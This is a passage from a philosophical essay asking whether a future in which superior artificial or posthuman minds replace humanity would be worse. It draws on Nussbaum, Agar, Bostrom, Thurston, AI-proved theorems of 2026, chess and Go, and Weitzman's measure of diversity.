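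Whether that would be a loss depends on what sort of value courage has. Medical skill is useful only because people fall ill, and nobody would prolong an illness to give doctors a use for their skill. Bierson contrasts this with Bach's concertos, which we value for their own sake even though they would be worth little if no one could hear. We value courage in both ways. A shipping company that left off lifeboats so its passengers could be heroic would be monstrous, yet we admire heroism for more than the lives it saves. Someone could therefore welcome a world that no longer needed courage and still regret its absence.

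Bierson's own solution is that the virtues are valuable mainly because they let us enjoy good conditions. Temperance, for example, stops us from tiring of our pleasures, which would be especially useful if we had to enjoy them forever. If he is right, a virtue that began as a remedy for human weakness might be worth even more to B's minds than to us.

Friendship and family life depend heavily on need. Nussbaum thinks that if children could survive without parents, and citizens without a city, human relationships would become optional and playful, like those of the Greek gods. Justice and generosity would also lose their seriousness if nobody needed the things being distributed or given. Bierson illustrates this with the widow in Luke's gospel, whose small gift is more generous than a rich man's large one because she has so little. A person with infinite money could never be generous with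 it, because no gift would leave her with less.

Fischer answers that immortal children would still need protection from injury and fear, and that a failed marriage might be worse for people who could be unhappy about it indefinitely. This shows that love does not require death, but one part of friendship does seem to require scarcity. When you sit up all night with a sick friend, you give her some of your limited time and energy. A mind that could attend to a thousand things at once would look after her just as well and give up nothing, so the gesture would mean less, even though she would have no complaint about her care. Nussbaum makes a similar claim about risk when she finds "a beauty in the willingness to love someone in the face of love's instability".

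Grief is a harder case, because it is not obviously a good. We would doubt that a man loved his wife if her death left him cheerful, but no one would arrange a death to have more grief. In one of Fischer's examples, your daughter dies in an accident in the Himalayas, and five minutes later you die of a heart attack at home without hearing the news. Fischer thinks that her death harmed you even though you could not have known about it. If so, the misfortune was her death, and grief would only have been the right response to it. A world with fewer deaths would need less grief and would be no worse for that, though it might also have less of the tenderness that comes from knowing someone will not always be there.

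Grief and grudges also fade, partly because we forget, and many friendships would probably not survive if we remembered everything. But people with poor memories do not have noticeably better friendships, and B's minds might forgive more easily than we do without forgetting anything.

The value of slow effort varies from one activity to another. Fischer imagines an immortal philosopher with unlimited time to get a paper into a leading journal. Success would still mean something, because the standards would be as high as ever, the rejections would continue for longer, and colleagues would start to ask why someone so old had published only once. Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, accepts that an Olympic medal is worth less if the winner cheated, but points out that good health is just as valuable if it comes from a pill. He thinks greater mental powers would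 be like health. That seems right about the powers themselves, but some of the things we do with them, perhaps including working through a proof until we understand it, are more like the medal.

On this evidence, the second premise is true of fairly specific goods. B's minds could be brave, love one another and work hard. If they were very different from us, they could not risk their only life for a stranger or spend a large part of a short life raising a child. These goods matter, but the argument no longer shows that B would lack virtue or love.

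### Agar on having too much of a good thing

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks human enhancement is generally good but that we can have too much of it. His position depends on a distinction between moderate and radical enhancement, which Blackford (2021) sets out in *Destiny and Desire*. Moderate enhancement improves our abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans, while radical enhancement takes them far beyond that. Agar's benchmarks are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and Jeanne Calment's lifespan of 122 years. A genetic change that let you run like an Olympic sprinter would be moderate, while one that let you run like a cheetah would be radical.

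Agar believes that if we fully understood what radical enhancement involved, we would prefer to stay much as we are. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he defends what he calls species-relativism, the view that members of one species can rightly value experiences that have no value for members of another. Radical enhancement risks cutting us off from what we now care about. A club runner who gets ten minutes faster over a marathon is still part of the sport, but if she could finish in a few minutes, she would have nobody to race and no reason to train.

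Bostrom thinks we could keep most of what matters to us. People who learn to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs, and anyone who finds the old challenges too easy can look for harder ones. He allows that becoming posthuman might be bad for a man devoted to his wife, if she most wants him to stay as he is. But Bostrom considers this a special case, because greater powers would help us keep most of our commitments.

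Bostrom's own description of the early stages of enhancement gives Agar some support. As your mind improves, you stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football with your old friends, and you find new friends to discuss more significant things with. Bostrom presents this as part of an obvious improvement, but the old friends might see it differently, and it happens while your abilities are still within the normal human range. Enjoying a folk song now and then also differs from belonging to a village that sings it.

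Agar's argument is about what is good for the people who undergo enhancement, so it applies to only one of the routes to B. People might lose things they valued if humanity gradually modified itself, but artificial minds that took our place would have lost nothing, because they never had those things.

### Goodness and the human form of life

*Moral Enhancement and the Human Condition* (2018) goes further than Agar. It holds that judgments of human goodness rest on the human form of life and lose their point without it. Philippa Foot's discussion of promises, which Bierson quotes, shows what this could mean. Children depend on adults for many years, and their parents may die in that time, so it matters greatly to parents that others will keep a promise to look after the children. Such a promise would have no point among beings who arrived fully grown and never died, and it would be odd to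 praise them for being likely to keep it.

If all our moral standards are like this, we should doubt B's score for moral consistency. We assumed that its minds are more morally consistent than we are, but they might be consistent by standards that suit a different life. For the same reason, we can't say that they are worse than us, since our standards may not suit their life. The form-of-life argument therefore removes a reason to rank B above A but gives no reason to rank it below. To conclude that we should keep the human form of life, we would have to add a reason such as Cohen's or Williams's.

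Bostrom considers a similar argument about plants. Becoming a rhododendron would not be good for a clover, because a thriving clover is already doing as well as a clover can, and someone might say the same about humans becoming posthuman. He answers that people, unlike plants, take an interest in things, including things outside their present way of life. Our need for sleep gives us no reason to refuse a change that would remove the need. He also doubts that we can work out what is good for us from human nature. Evolution shaped us to spread our genes, and he knows of no moral philosopher who thinks that is the purpose of life. If our purpose is to reason, as Aristotle thought, better reasoners would fulfil it better.

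Blackford cites the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who observes that we can judge human nature to be a mixture of good and bad, so our standard of goodness must be somewhat independent of it. That is true, but we may call our violent streak bad because of what it does to human lives, and that standard is still based on what is good for humans. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Blackford also discusses, asks why we shouldn't resent being confined to the merely human. Someone might prefer an endless life to one full of human values.

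The form-of-life argument works best for virtues like keeping promises and much less well for pain. If B's minds were in agony, we could judge that to be bad without knowing how they raised their young. Some of our judgments therefore apply to very different minds, and B's higher welfare can still count in its favour.

### The valley and what lies beyond it

Bostrom counts a being as posthuman if at least one of its general capacities to stay healthy, think or feel far exceeds the present human range. Someone who lived for a thousand years and thought exactly as we do would qualify, so some of the goods he describes don't require human ways of thinking to end. Elsewhere he wonders what Beethoven or Goethe would have become if they were still alive and vigorous, though he admits they might have grown grumpy with age.

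Bostrom's more ambitious argument is that posthumans could think more thoughts, feel more emotions and follow more courses through life than we can, so the range of lives open to them is much larger than ours. He compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and suggests that such a large country probably contains something of great value. It would be unimaginative to suppose that all the best ways of living are in the valley. Children cannot understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, and there may be emotions that we cannot understand either.

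The analogy assumes that the tribe can always come home, but posthumans may be unable to return to goods that depend on a limit they no longer have. So we can't assume that they could do everything we do and more, which would make the best life open to them at least as good as the best open to us. They could impose limits on themselves, as climbers do when they walk up a mountain that has a railway. A limit that can be dropped at any time can make a good game, but Nussbaum's point was that hunger and death are not games.

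### Who could compare the two

John Stuart Mill thought that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. Bostrom uses a similar test. Most healthy 90-year-olds want to live another year, and they are in a better position to know than young people, who often say they would not want to live past 90. He cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which 40.8 per cent would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health. The people who might have had to decide for the patients expected them to give up far more time than they would. Similarly, most paraplegics find their lives worth living, while many able-bodied people think they would rather die than be paraplegic.

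Bostrom takes this as evidence that beings with greater capacities could tell us whether those capacities are worth having. But the findings show that outsiders often underrate lives they have not lived, and B's minds would be outsiders to human life. They might underrate life with a short lifespan and a poor memory, as able-bodied people often underrate life in a wheelchair. The findings also suggest that people tend to be satisfied with the life they have. If so, our approval of A and their approval of B would be little evidence of which was better.

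Bostrom also notes that, among humans, gifted musicians seem keener to improve than people with no ear for music, which suggests that musical ability stays rewarding as it grows. He concedes in a note that they may have become good because they were unusually keen to begin with. Even if that isn't the explanation, a musician who wants to play better does not necessarily want to become a being for whom Mozart is background noise.

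To compare a human life with a posthuman one properly, we would need someone who had experienced both. Nagel's point about bats suggests how difficult that is. If I imagine hanging upside down and catching insects in my mouth, I learn only what it would be like for me to behave as a bat does. A mind that knew far more than we do might have the same trouble imagining our experience. It could predict everything a nervous father would say at his daughter's wedding without knowing how he felt.

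Bostrom thinks a person could survive becoming posthuman if the change was gradual and she kept her memories, as we survive growing up. But having been human might not make her a good judge of human life, just as adults, who were once children, are not always good judges of childhood. Most of us would now find an afternoon of hide-and-seek dull, but this does not show that it was worth little when we were six.

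The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences like this transformative, because they change what you want and you cannot know what they are like until you have had them. Her best-known example is the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and tell you it is wonderful, but they now have the tastes of vampires. You could decide by what you want today, which ignores the person you will be, or by what you would want afterwards, which means relying on preferences you don't yet have. Blackford thinks we have no real alternative to using our present values. These usually include some openness to change, which lets people choose parenthood or a new career. But he doubts that this openness extends to something as unprecedented as radical enhancement, so he favours going slowly.

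Paul suggests that we can sometimes choose a new experience because we want to find out what it is like. That reason doesn't help much with the test case, because if separate minds replaced us, none of the people who chose B would be there to find out.

### Whether we can judge inhuman futures at all

In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel concludes that we cannot make moral judgments about inhuman futures. He asks what the murder of one individual would mean to a mind the size of a planet, or to a digital mind that could copy itself without limit. He thinks our ethics would no more apply to such minds than to lions. He proposes the Shakespeare Test to tell whether a future is still human, based on whether its civilisation still reflects Shakespeare's work and whether its members could still appreciate it.

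Hoel doesn't keep to this conclusion. He calls a world in which Shakespeare is obsolete a horror, and says that anything other than humans would be "unrecognizable and immoral". But we can't call such a world immoral if we are unable to judge it. He also condemns particular inhuman futures for intelligible reasons. He expects genetically designed people to be arrogant and cruel, and he fears that unconscious machines would extinguish consciousness. These are moral judgments about very strange societies, and there is nothing obviously wrong with making them.

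Hoel's examples show only that some of our moral concepts would need revision or would not apply. Destroying one of a million identical copies of a mind may not be murder as we understand it, but it would still matter if the copy suffered before we deleted it. Hoel thinks we rightly feel less for an octopus than for a monkey, but it is still wrong to torment an octopus, and we can know this without knowing what its life is like.

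Hoel could avoid the contradiction by saying that he judges inhuman futures only from a human point of view. His horror would then be a form of the loyalty that Williams defended. His test also conflicts with Nussbaum's view of death. Hoel thinks people who had got rid of disease and even death could still recognize themselves in Shakespeare, and notes that many characters in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are immortal. If he is right, human ways of thinking could survive without mortality, the limit Nussbaum considered most important.

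We can judge some features of B, and our ignorance of the rest shouldn't decide the matter, even though Bostrom's valley seems to show that what we don't know about is probably better. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 1,000 human ways of living and 999,000 posthuman ones, and that we know nothing about their value, so every ranking of them is equally likely. There is then a 99.9 per cent chance that the best is posthuman, and the same chance that the worst is. A posthuman life picked at random has an even chance of being better than a human life picked at random, but only one chance in 1,001 of being better than the best human life. So the tribe has a good reason to send out explorers, but no reason to abandon the valley for a random spot on the other side of the ridge.

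B is not a random spot, because we are assuming that its minds outscore us, but we don't know how it compares with A in goods that the scores leave out. A defender of A can't show that B lacks such goods by pointing out that we are sure of ours and that nobody can name a single one in B. A six-year-old could say the same about adulthood, and she would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to look forward to. Her ignorance wouldn't show that growing up was worth it either. To settle that, she would have to learn something specific about adult life, such as that people fall in love, or that they no longer want to play hide-and-seek.

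## What measurable standards leave out

B's minds outscore the people of A, but B may not be better. Nobody can list everything worth having in a posthuman life, so the scores may leave some of it out.

### From higher scores to a better future

This inference holds only if the measures cover everything that matters and a given score means the same thing for a successor as for a human.

A list of measures can be incomplete. Parents who choose a school by its exam results may find that its pupils are miserable. If they check for happiness too, they may still miss that the school teaches children to look down on everyone else. But an omission does not by itself reverse a ranking. Suppose B leads A by 30 points across everything we measure. A is better only if what we left out favours A by more than 30 points, and it might favour B instead. So B's lead is still some evidence that B is better.

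The same score can also mean different things for different minds. Well-being surveys often ask people to place their lives on a ladder that runs from the worst life they can imagine to the best. If B's minds can imagine far better lives than we can, one that puts itself on the seventh rung might be better off than a human on the ninth. Scores could also overstate welfare, since a designer could build minds that would choose the top rung whatever happened to them. The test case assumes that B has higher welfare, but anyone who faced such a choice in real life would have only the survey answers as evidence.

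The same problem arises when we use one thing as a sign of another. A neighbour who writes a touching letter of condolence has probably felt some sympathy, but a computer program may write an equally touching letter although nobody has felt anything. If we compared people and programs by their letters, we would be measuring sympathy only in the people.

### Values invented to fit

A successionist can reply that anyone whose favourite scores worse can claim it has something the scores miss. Imagine a violinist who plays an old Italian violin and a new one behind a screen. The audience keeps preferring the new one, and each time he says the old one has a soul they can't hear. No result could change his mind. A nobleman could have defended duelling in a similar way, by claiming it had a value that couldn't be measured.

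A column in Mint (2026) describes a recent example. Freud thought science had dealt human vanity three blows, from Copernicus, Darwin and his own discovery of the unconscious. The German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski adds a fourth, that machines will outdo us in intelligence. He concludes that we were wrong to think intelligence made us special, and that *Geist*, or spirit, does, which includes an inner life of suffering, hope and fear. The columnist objects that Safranski simply assumes AI will never be conscious. German philosophers were praising *Geist* long before there were computers, so Safranski didn't invent the idea in response to AI, but the timing of his appeal to it is still suspicious. In any case, B's minds are conscious, so this kind of spirit would not distinguish us from them.

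In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and the leading mathematician Terence Tao warn that belief in a special human quality could become a "god of the gaps" philosophy, whose defenders claim fewer achievements as uniquely human each time AI improves. Borretti is ruder in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, which lists the ways people "cope" with AI's success in mathematics and describes how events are likely to refute each one.

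An appeal to an unmeasured value is more than an excuse if some test could have counted against it. The violinist would have a much stronger case if he could pick out his old violin blindfolded by the quality he describes. The appeal is also stronger if people cared about the value before anything threatened it and gave up something else to get it. Above all, defenders of human thinking should say what a successor would have to do to show that it had the value too, and they should be prepared to accept that result.

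Asking this of them is risky, because once we can test for a value, we can add it to the list of measures, and B's minds may score higher on it too.

### Thurston on theorems and understanding

Mathematics is a good test case because computers can check its results very strictly. When a mathematician writes a proof in the programming language Lean, software will reject any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones, but no such software can check whether anybody understands the proof.

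In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that mathematicians were wrong to measure progress by the number of theorems they proved, because their real contribution was ways for people to understand and think about mathematics. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computation to prove that four colours are enough for any map, the result was controversial. Thurston thought this was because mathematicians wanted to understand the result as well as know it was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was correct.

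Thurston's example of understanding is the derivative, from calculus. We can think of it as the slope of a curve, as a speed, or as how the curve looks under stronger and stronger microscopes. We can also learn it as a set of rules for manipulating symbols. Two students could get full marks on the same exercises even if one knew only the rules and the other could see why they worked. The difference would probably show only when they met an unfamiliar problem.

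Thurston also had evidence from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the subject and warning students away from it, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". By his account, plenty of interesting questions remained, but his papers were very hard for outsiders to follow, and newcomers saw little credit left to win. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he sent notes explaining his ways of thinking to about 1,200 people and left room for others by being slow to publish proofs, and that field flourished.

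If mathematicians mainly wanted a stock of theorems, foliations should have been a wonderful subject to work in, yet people left it. Thurston's claim, unlike the violinist's, therefore has consequences we can check. Still, these are only two cases, both from his own career. People may have left foliations because they wanted credit more than understanding, and Thurston admits that they wanted both.

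*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget what provoked it. He was defending himself against the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had complained that one of his greatest results was a grand insight without a fully published proof. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they reply that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from what satisfies him. This seems fair, since lesser mathematicians may need the details to understand anything.

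Thurston italicizes the word "people" and suggests, half seriously, that mathematicians are "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics". By that definition B has no mathematics, however much its minds know. But his examples don't support such a strong claim, because they contrast theorems somebody understands with theorems nobody understands, and B's minds may understand their theorems far better than we understand ours. To use Thurston in favour of A, we would have to show that it matters that humans are the ones who understand.

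### What AI proved in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that this took thousands of AI agents 88 hours. A month later, the company released 722 manuscripts at once. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took about three hours of computing.

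On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* describes a proof of 17 million lines of Lean, which two independent groups confirmed the next day. Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it too unreadable to release. Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify the result, said mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not know what it was.

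Until recently, anyone who proved a famous theorem had to understand the proof, so a solved problem was a reliable sign that somebody had learned something. Three days after OpenAI's September announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Tao, published a letter in which they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A machine can now solve a problem without anyone understanding the solution, so a solution means something different when a machine finds it, as with the letter of condolence.

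Klowden and Tao had described the danger in March. They say that human proofs have a "smell" from which experienced readers can tell where the difficulty lies and whether the strategy is sensible, long before checking each line. An AI trained only to be formally correct could produce "odourless" proofs that pass every check and teach us very little. A proof can also pass when the formal statement is not the one we meant to prove. Fermat's last theorem, for example, says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If an AI's formal statement allows a to be zero, any equal b and c solve the equation, and the software will certify a valid proof that the theorem, as stated, is false.

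Mathematicians disagree about how much they have lost because of the new results. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, said people had really wanted to know why the Riemann hypothesis was true, since almost nobody had doubted it. Tao, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, compared the proof to strip-mining, which gets the fruits and leaves the landscape barren. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports his view, from the spring, that researchers who work towards a proof by hand gain expertise, notice new questions, and leave a record of dead ends for others.

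Frank Calegari, a number theorist in Chicago, was more cheerful. He said that Alpöge had in effect found the right volume in a library of all possible books, and that work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin. Alpöge himself wrote of both losing "a principal guiding light" and a dawn across science, in the announcement quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

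Whether Tao or Calegari is right depends on whether people now work through the proof. The history of foliations is discouraging, because mathematicians left that field when it filled up with forbidding results and they saw little credit left in it. They could move to another field then, but that may not help now if AI is solving the open problems in every field. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some researchers have already stopped ending their papers with open conjectures, in case bots pick them up. On the other hand, Alpöge expects someone to simplify his argument enormously, and AI may get better at explaining itself. Mathematicians have found many familiar ideas in the 199-page AI-written paper on one of OpenAI's October results, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. If that continues, humans could understand much more mathematics than they would have without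 AI.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will seem weaker over time. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed many times. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. This shows that no one person has to understand a whole proof. But people wrote those pages, so presumably someone understood each part, whereas Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

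### A test of understanding

Theoretical computer scientists have begun to test for understanding directly. STOC, one of their leading conferences, has new rules for 2027. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding those problems or why anyone cares about them. The organisers worried about talks by people who couldn't answer basic questions about their own work. They also expected many more papers, so they limited each author to five. The two previous conferences had each drawn about 800 submissions, and STOC lists 1,665 for 2027.

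Each STOC paper now needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas and difficulties. Under the conference's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help prepare the slides, but a human author has to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

This meets much of what we asked of the violinist, because an author can fail. Someone could still memorise a good script without understanding it. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, and Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that Tao and others want stronger oral defences for students. Philosophers still disagree about what the examiners should look for. An essay in Boston Review mentions two suggestions, that understanding a proof means being able to reconstruct the plan behind it, or that it means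 having the abilities needed to reason successfully. On either account, we could test understanding with a task such as repairing a damaged proof or adapting it to a new problem.

But an AI could attempt the same tasks. Klowden and Tao suggest that, for now, the ability to explain and defend how one arrived at a proof separates people from machines, and they wonder whether we would change the standard again if AI learned to do it. If understanding consists in abilities like these, B's minds probably have more of it than we do. So mathematical understanding has a real value that a count of theorems leaves out, but B apparently has plenty of it. STOC's requirement of a human speaker doesn't change this, because the conference exists so that people can learn from one another. That is a good reason to want human speakers even if a machine would explain the paper better.

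### A Copernican view of human thought

Klowden and Tao ask how we should think about ourselves if AI matches or exceeds human experts in every practical way. Treating mathematics as a game with symbols, in which it makes no difference who moves them, doesn't help us decide what to study or how to inspire students. Insisting that humans have some special quality no machine will ever have risks a "god of the gaps" argument, which has to retreat whenever machines gain a new ability. Some enthusiasts would rather stop worrying about human contributions altogether, but that might leave us unable to understand, let alone control, the systems that run our civilisation.

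They prefer an analogy with astronomy. People once believed that the Earth was the centre of the universe, then discovered that it was one planet among many. We still care more about the Earth than about other planets, and this is consistent even if those planets would matter just as much to any inhabitants they had. Human intelligence could likewise be one kind among several and still be the kind we mostly care about. We could also learn something about our own thinking by looking at it from outside.

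This attractive view has an advantage over Safranski's because it doesn't depend on finding something that we do better than machines. It is close to Williams's defence of loyalty, without his hostility to comparisons. But Klowden and Tao are writing about coexistence. People kept living on the Earth after Copernicus argued that it was not at the centre of the universe. In the test case, only one of the two planets will be inhabited. We may care most about ours, but we can't infer from that what an impartial observer would miss if it were empty.

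### Chess, Go and who is left to play

Chess is Klowden and Tao's main example of people continuing to think after machines have beaten them. Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and no human can now compete with the best programs. Yet according to an essay in Nautilus, more people play chess today than ever before. Chess.com has passed 150 million members, and grandmasters use the programs as coaches. Similarly, a Bugatti could cover the distance of a marathon in about 12 minutes, roughly a tenth of the men's record time, and no one thinks this makes running one pointless.

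Go gives some evidence of what happens to players' thinking when programs surpass them. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used a Go program stronger than any human to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also tried more moves that had never been recorded, and these became more closely associated with good play.

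That is encouraging, because it suggests that people can respond to defeat by thinking harder instead of giving up. But the study used a Go program to judge the moves. A higher score means that the program rated a player's choices as nearly as good as its own, so human Go may have improved partly by becoming more like machine Go. We can't tell from the study how many of the new moves players understood and how many they had memorised. Klowden and Tao describe a livelier relationship between people and programs in chess, where people also look for weaknesses in the programs and invent competitions that allow different amounts of AI help.

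Mathematics may not withstand stronger machines as well as chess has. A chess player wants to beat another person, and a stronger program takes nothing away from that win. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, thinks AI proofs are as irrelevant to mathematics as a helicopter that could fly to the top of Everest would be to mountaineering. But mathematicians very much wanted to know why the Riemann hypothesis was true, whereas climbers never climbed Everest to learn what was on the summit. Mathematicians also need salaries, and Hannah Fry, quoted in the same article, asks how universities will justify a mathematics department if machines make discoveries faster and more cheaply. She worries that pure mathematics will survive only as a recreation. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who attended a meeting on the subject at OpenAI's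 offices in August, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that human expertise could be "totally lost".

People can also stop passing a skill on for reasons that have little to do with whether it is still worth having. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *On the day the Riemann hypothesis fell to AI*, a father has been teaching his five-year-old son arithmetic for 20 minutes a day. On the evening of the proof, the boy asks whether they will be doing maths. His father says maybe tomorrow, but tells the reader it won't be. One reader replied that this was like giving up swimming because there are submarines. I think the reader is right, since a five-year-old couldn't have proved the hypothesis anyway and the boy seems to have liked the lessons. But if enough parents and universities made the father's choice, human mathematics could disappear without anyone having shown that it was worthless.

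Chess and Go show that a human way of thinking can survive being beaten by machines, as long as some people want to keep it going. This is a good reason to doubt that being outscored makes our thinking pointless. Future A could be well worth living in even alongside much cleverer minds, and their cleverness alone would be no reason for us to stop thinking in our own way.

The popularity of chess among humans is much weaker evidence that the end of human thinking would be a loss to anyone else. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes Thurston's later remark that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians", but B could have a living community of its own, whose members took great pleasure in explaining things to one another. They might even play chess, and perhaps make themselves forgetful enough to enjoy it. If they preferred a game between two tired grandmasters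 to anything they could play themselves, that would be evidence of a value in human thinking that other minds could recognise. The enthusiasm of 150 million people on Chess.com can't show this, because we would expect humans to enjoy human games whether or not any other mind would see the point of them.

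## The value of there being different kinds of mind

Even if B's minds saw no point in human chess, they might miss having anyone around who thought differently from them. Many people would be sorry if the world had only one kind of bear, whichever kind it was. If the same goes for minds, we have a reason to regret the end of human thinking just because it is different, whether or not we feel loyal to humanity or believe human thinking is especially good.

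### Variety as a means and as an end

Different minds are useful to one another because people who picture a problem differently look for the answer in different places. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) cites Lu Hong and Scott Page's result that a group of diverse problem solvers can outperform a group of the most able ones.

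Different kinds of mind also make different mistakes. Suppose a successor mind misses one error in ten. A second copy of it would probably miss the same ones, so it would add very little. A human who misses three errors in ten is a worse checker, but she would still be useful if her mistakes were unrelated to the successor's, because only three errors in a hundred would get past them both. However, a different kind of successor that also missed one in ten, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's, would be a better choice than the human, because only one error in a hundred would get past both successors.

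In the test case, B's minds already know more than the people of A, without any contribution from us. A defender of A can answer that errors shared by all of B's minds might not show up in their scores, since minds can be perfectly consistent about morality and all be wrong. This is a good reason to keep some outsiders, but it would disappear if B had got everything right.

To find out whether variety is also valuable for its own sake, we have to imagine that it is no longer useful. Suppose the inhabitants of two planets are equally happy and have nothing left to learn from science, but everyone on the first planet thinks alike, while the second has a hundred kinds of mind. Many of us would be gladder that the second planet existed. But we may only be responding to how much more interesting it would be to visit.

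### Shiller on pandas and people

Shiller considers the objection that we should keep humanity for the same reason we keep gorillas, giant pandas and blue whales. These animals' lives may be less valuable than the average human's, but we don't think we should eradicate them and settle their land. Shiller agrees that something would be lost if we destroyed nature to fill the Earth with identical happy machines, but doubts that this gives us much reason to keep humanity.

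One reply is that artificial minds could be more varied than we are. Humans have much the same bodies, goals and interests, while designers could give artificial creatures a far greater range of forms. The land and energy that support a large human population might therefore support more variety if artificial creatures used them instead. Someone might object that natural variety counts for more than artificial variety. Shiller has trouble sympathising with this, and adds that humans have been terrible for natural variety and that a well-run artificial population could give most of the planet back to other species. More forest would mean more kinds of animal mind, so the point has some force here, though it would not add any minds that argue or tell stories.

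Shiller also thinks it may be unfair to create beings who are worse off just to add variety. We can value what disabled people bring to a society and still think it wrong to disable someone to get more of it. But disabling someone harms a person who already exists, whereas a child born in future A, like the people born into a ruined climate, would not otherwise have existed. We might still think it better to create a happier machine instead of her, but that judgment again rests on the principle of Future Beneficence, not on fairness to the child.

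The reply that a token human population would be enough is much stronger. Shiller doubts that, if a species is worth preserving, it matters whether we preserve more than a few of its members. This argument works better for a species than for a way of thinking. A few thousand people could keep talking, joking and bringing up children, but they couldn't sustain thousands of languages, several legal traditions and an opera house. Still, they would preserve what all humans have in common, and keeping so few people would require giving up very little.

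Nobody in B thinks in a human way, so the test case rules out a village of people who do. But anyone who objects to B only because it lacks variety should be satisfied if we added one such village. I doubt many people who dislike B would be, which suggests that variety is not their main concern.

### Adding up the differences

Whether replacing us would make the world's minds more or less varied depends on how we measure variety. The economist Martin Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, proposed a measure based on the distance between each pair of things in a collection. We add the things one at a time, and each contributes its distance from the nearest thing already there. If the order makes a difference, we use the order that gives the highest total. In symbols, the diversity V of a collection S is

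V(S) = max over i in S of [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)],

where d is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour among the rest. We can let a collection with only one member score 0.

Suppose there are two kinds of successor, 6 apart, and that humans are 10 from each. The successors score 6 and humans add 10, for a total diversity of 16. Now suppose humans disappear and the resources they needed are used to create two more kinds of successor, so that there are four, all 6 apart. The second, third and fourth each add 6, for a total of 18. Total diversity has gone up, although the most distinctive kind of mind has been lost.

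This supports Shiller's first reply, but only if giving up humans makes room for enough new kinds of successor. If it had made room for just one, the total would have fallen to 12. If there is room for everyone, four kinds of successor plus humans score 28, so by this measure we should keep humans whenever they don't crowd out too much else.

Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, found something similar when he applied the measure to the world's 15 species of crane, using genetic differences as distances. He estimated that the whooping crane had a 35 per cent chance of dying out in the wild within 50 years and the sandhill crane a 1 per cent chance. Yet slightly reducing the sandhill crane's risk would add more than twice as much to expected diversity as reducing the whooping crane's by the same amount, because the sandhill crane has no close relatives and the whooping crane has several.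 We are in the sandhill crane's position as long as our successors resemble one another more than they resemble us.

If total variety is all we care about, the rise from 16 to 18 fully makes up for the loss of humans. But we could also reasonably measure variety by the widest gap between any two kinds of mind. That gap shrinks from 10 to 6 when humans go, so the world becomes less varied. It isn't obvious whether a box with a red crayon and a blue one is more varied than a box with a dozen shades of blue.

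The result also depends on what we count as a kind. Weitzman admits that we could measure diversity among individuals, species or whole communities. If we split humanity into three cultures, each at a distance of 4 from the others, then humans and the original two successors score 24, and four successors no longer make up for losing us. But then we should look for cultures among the successors too.

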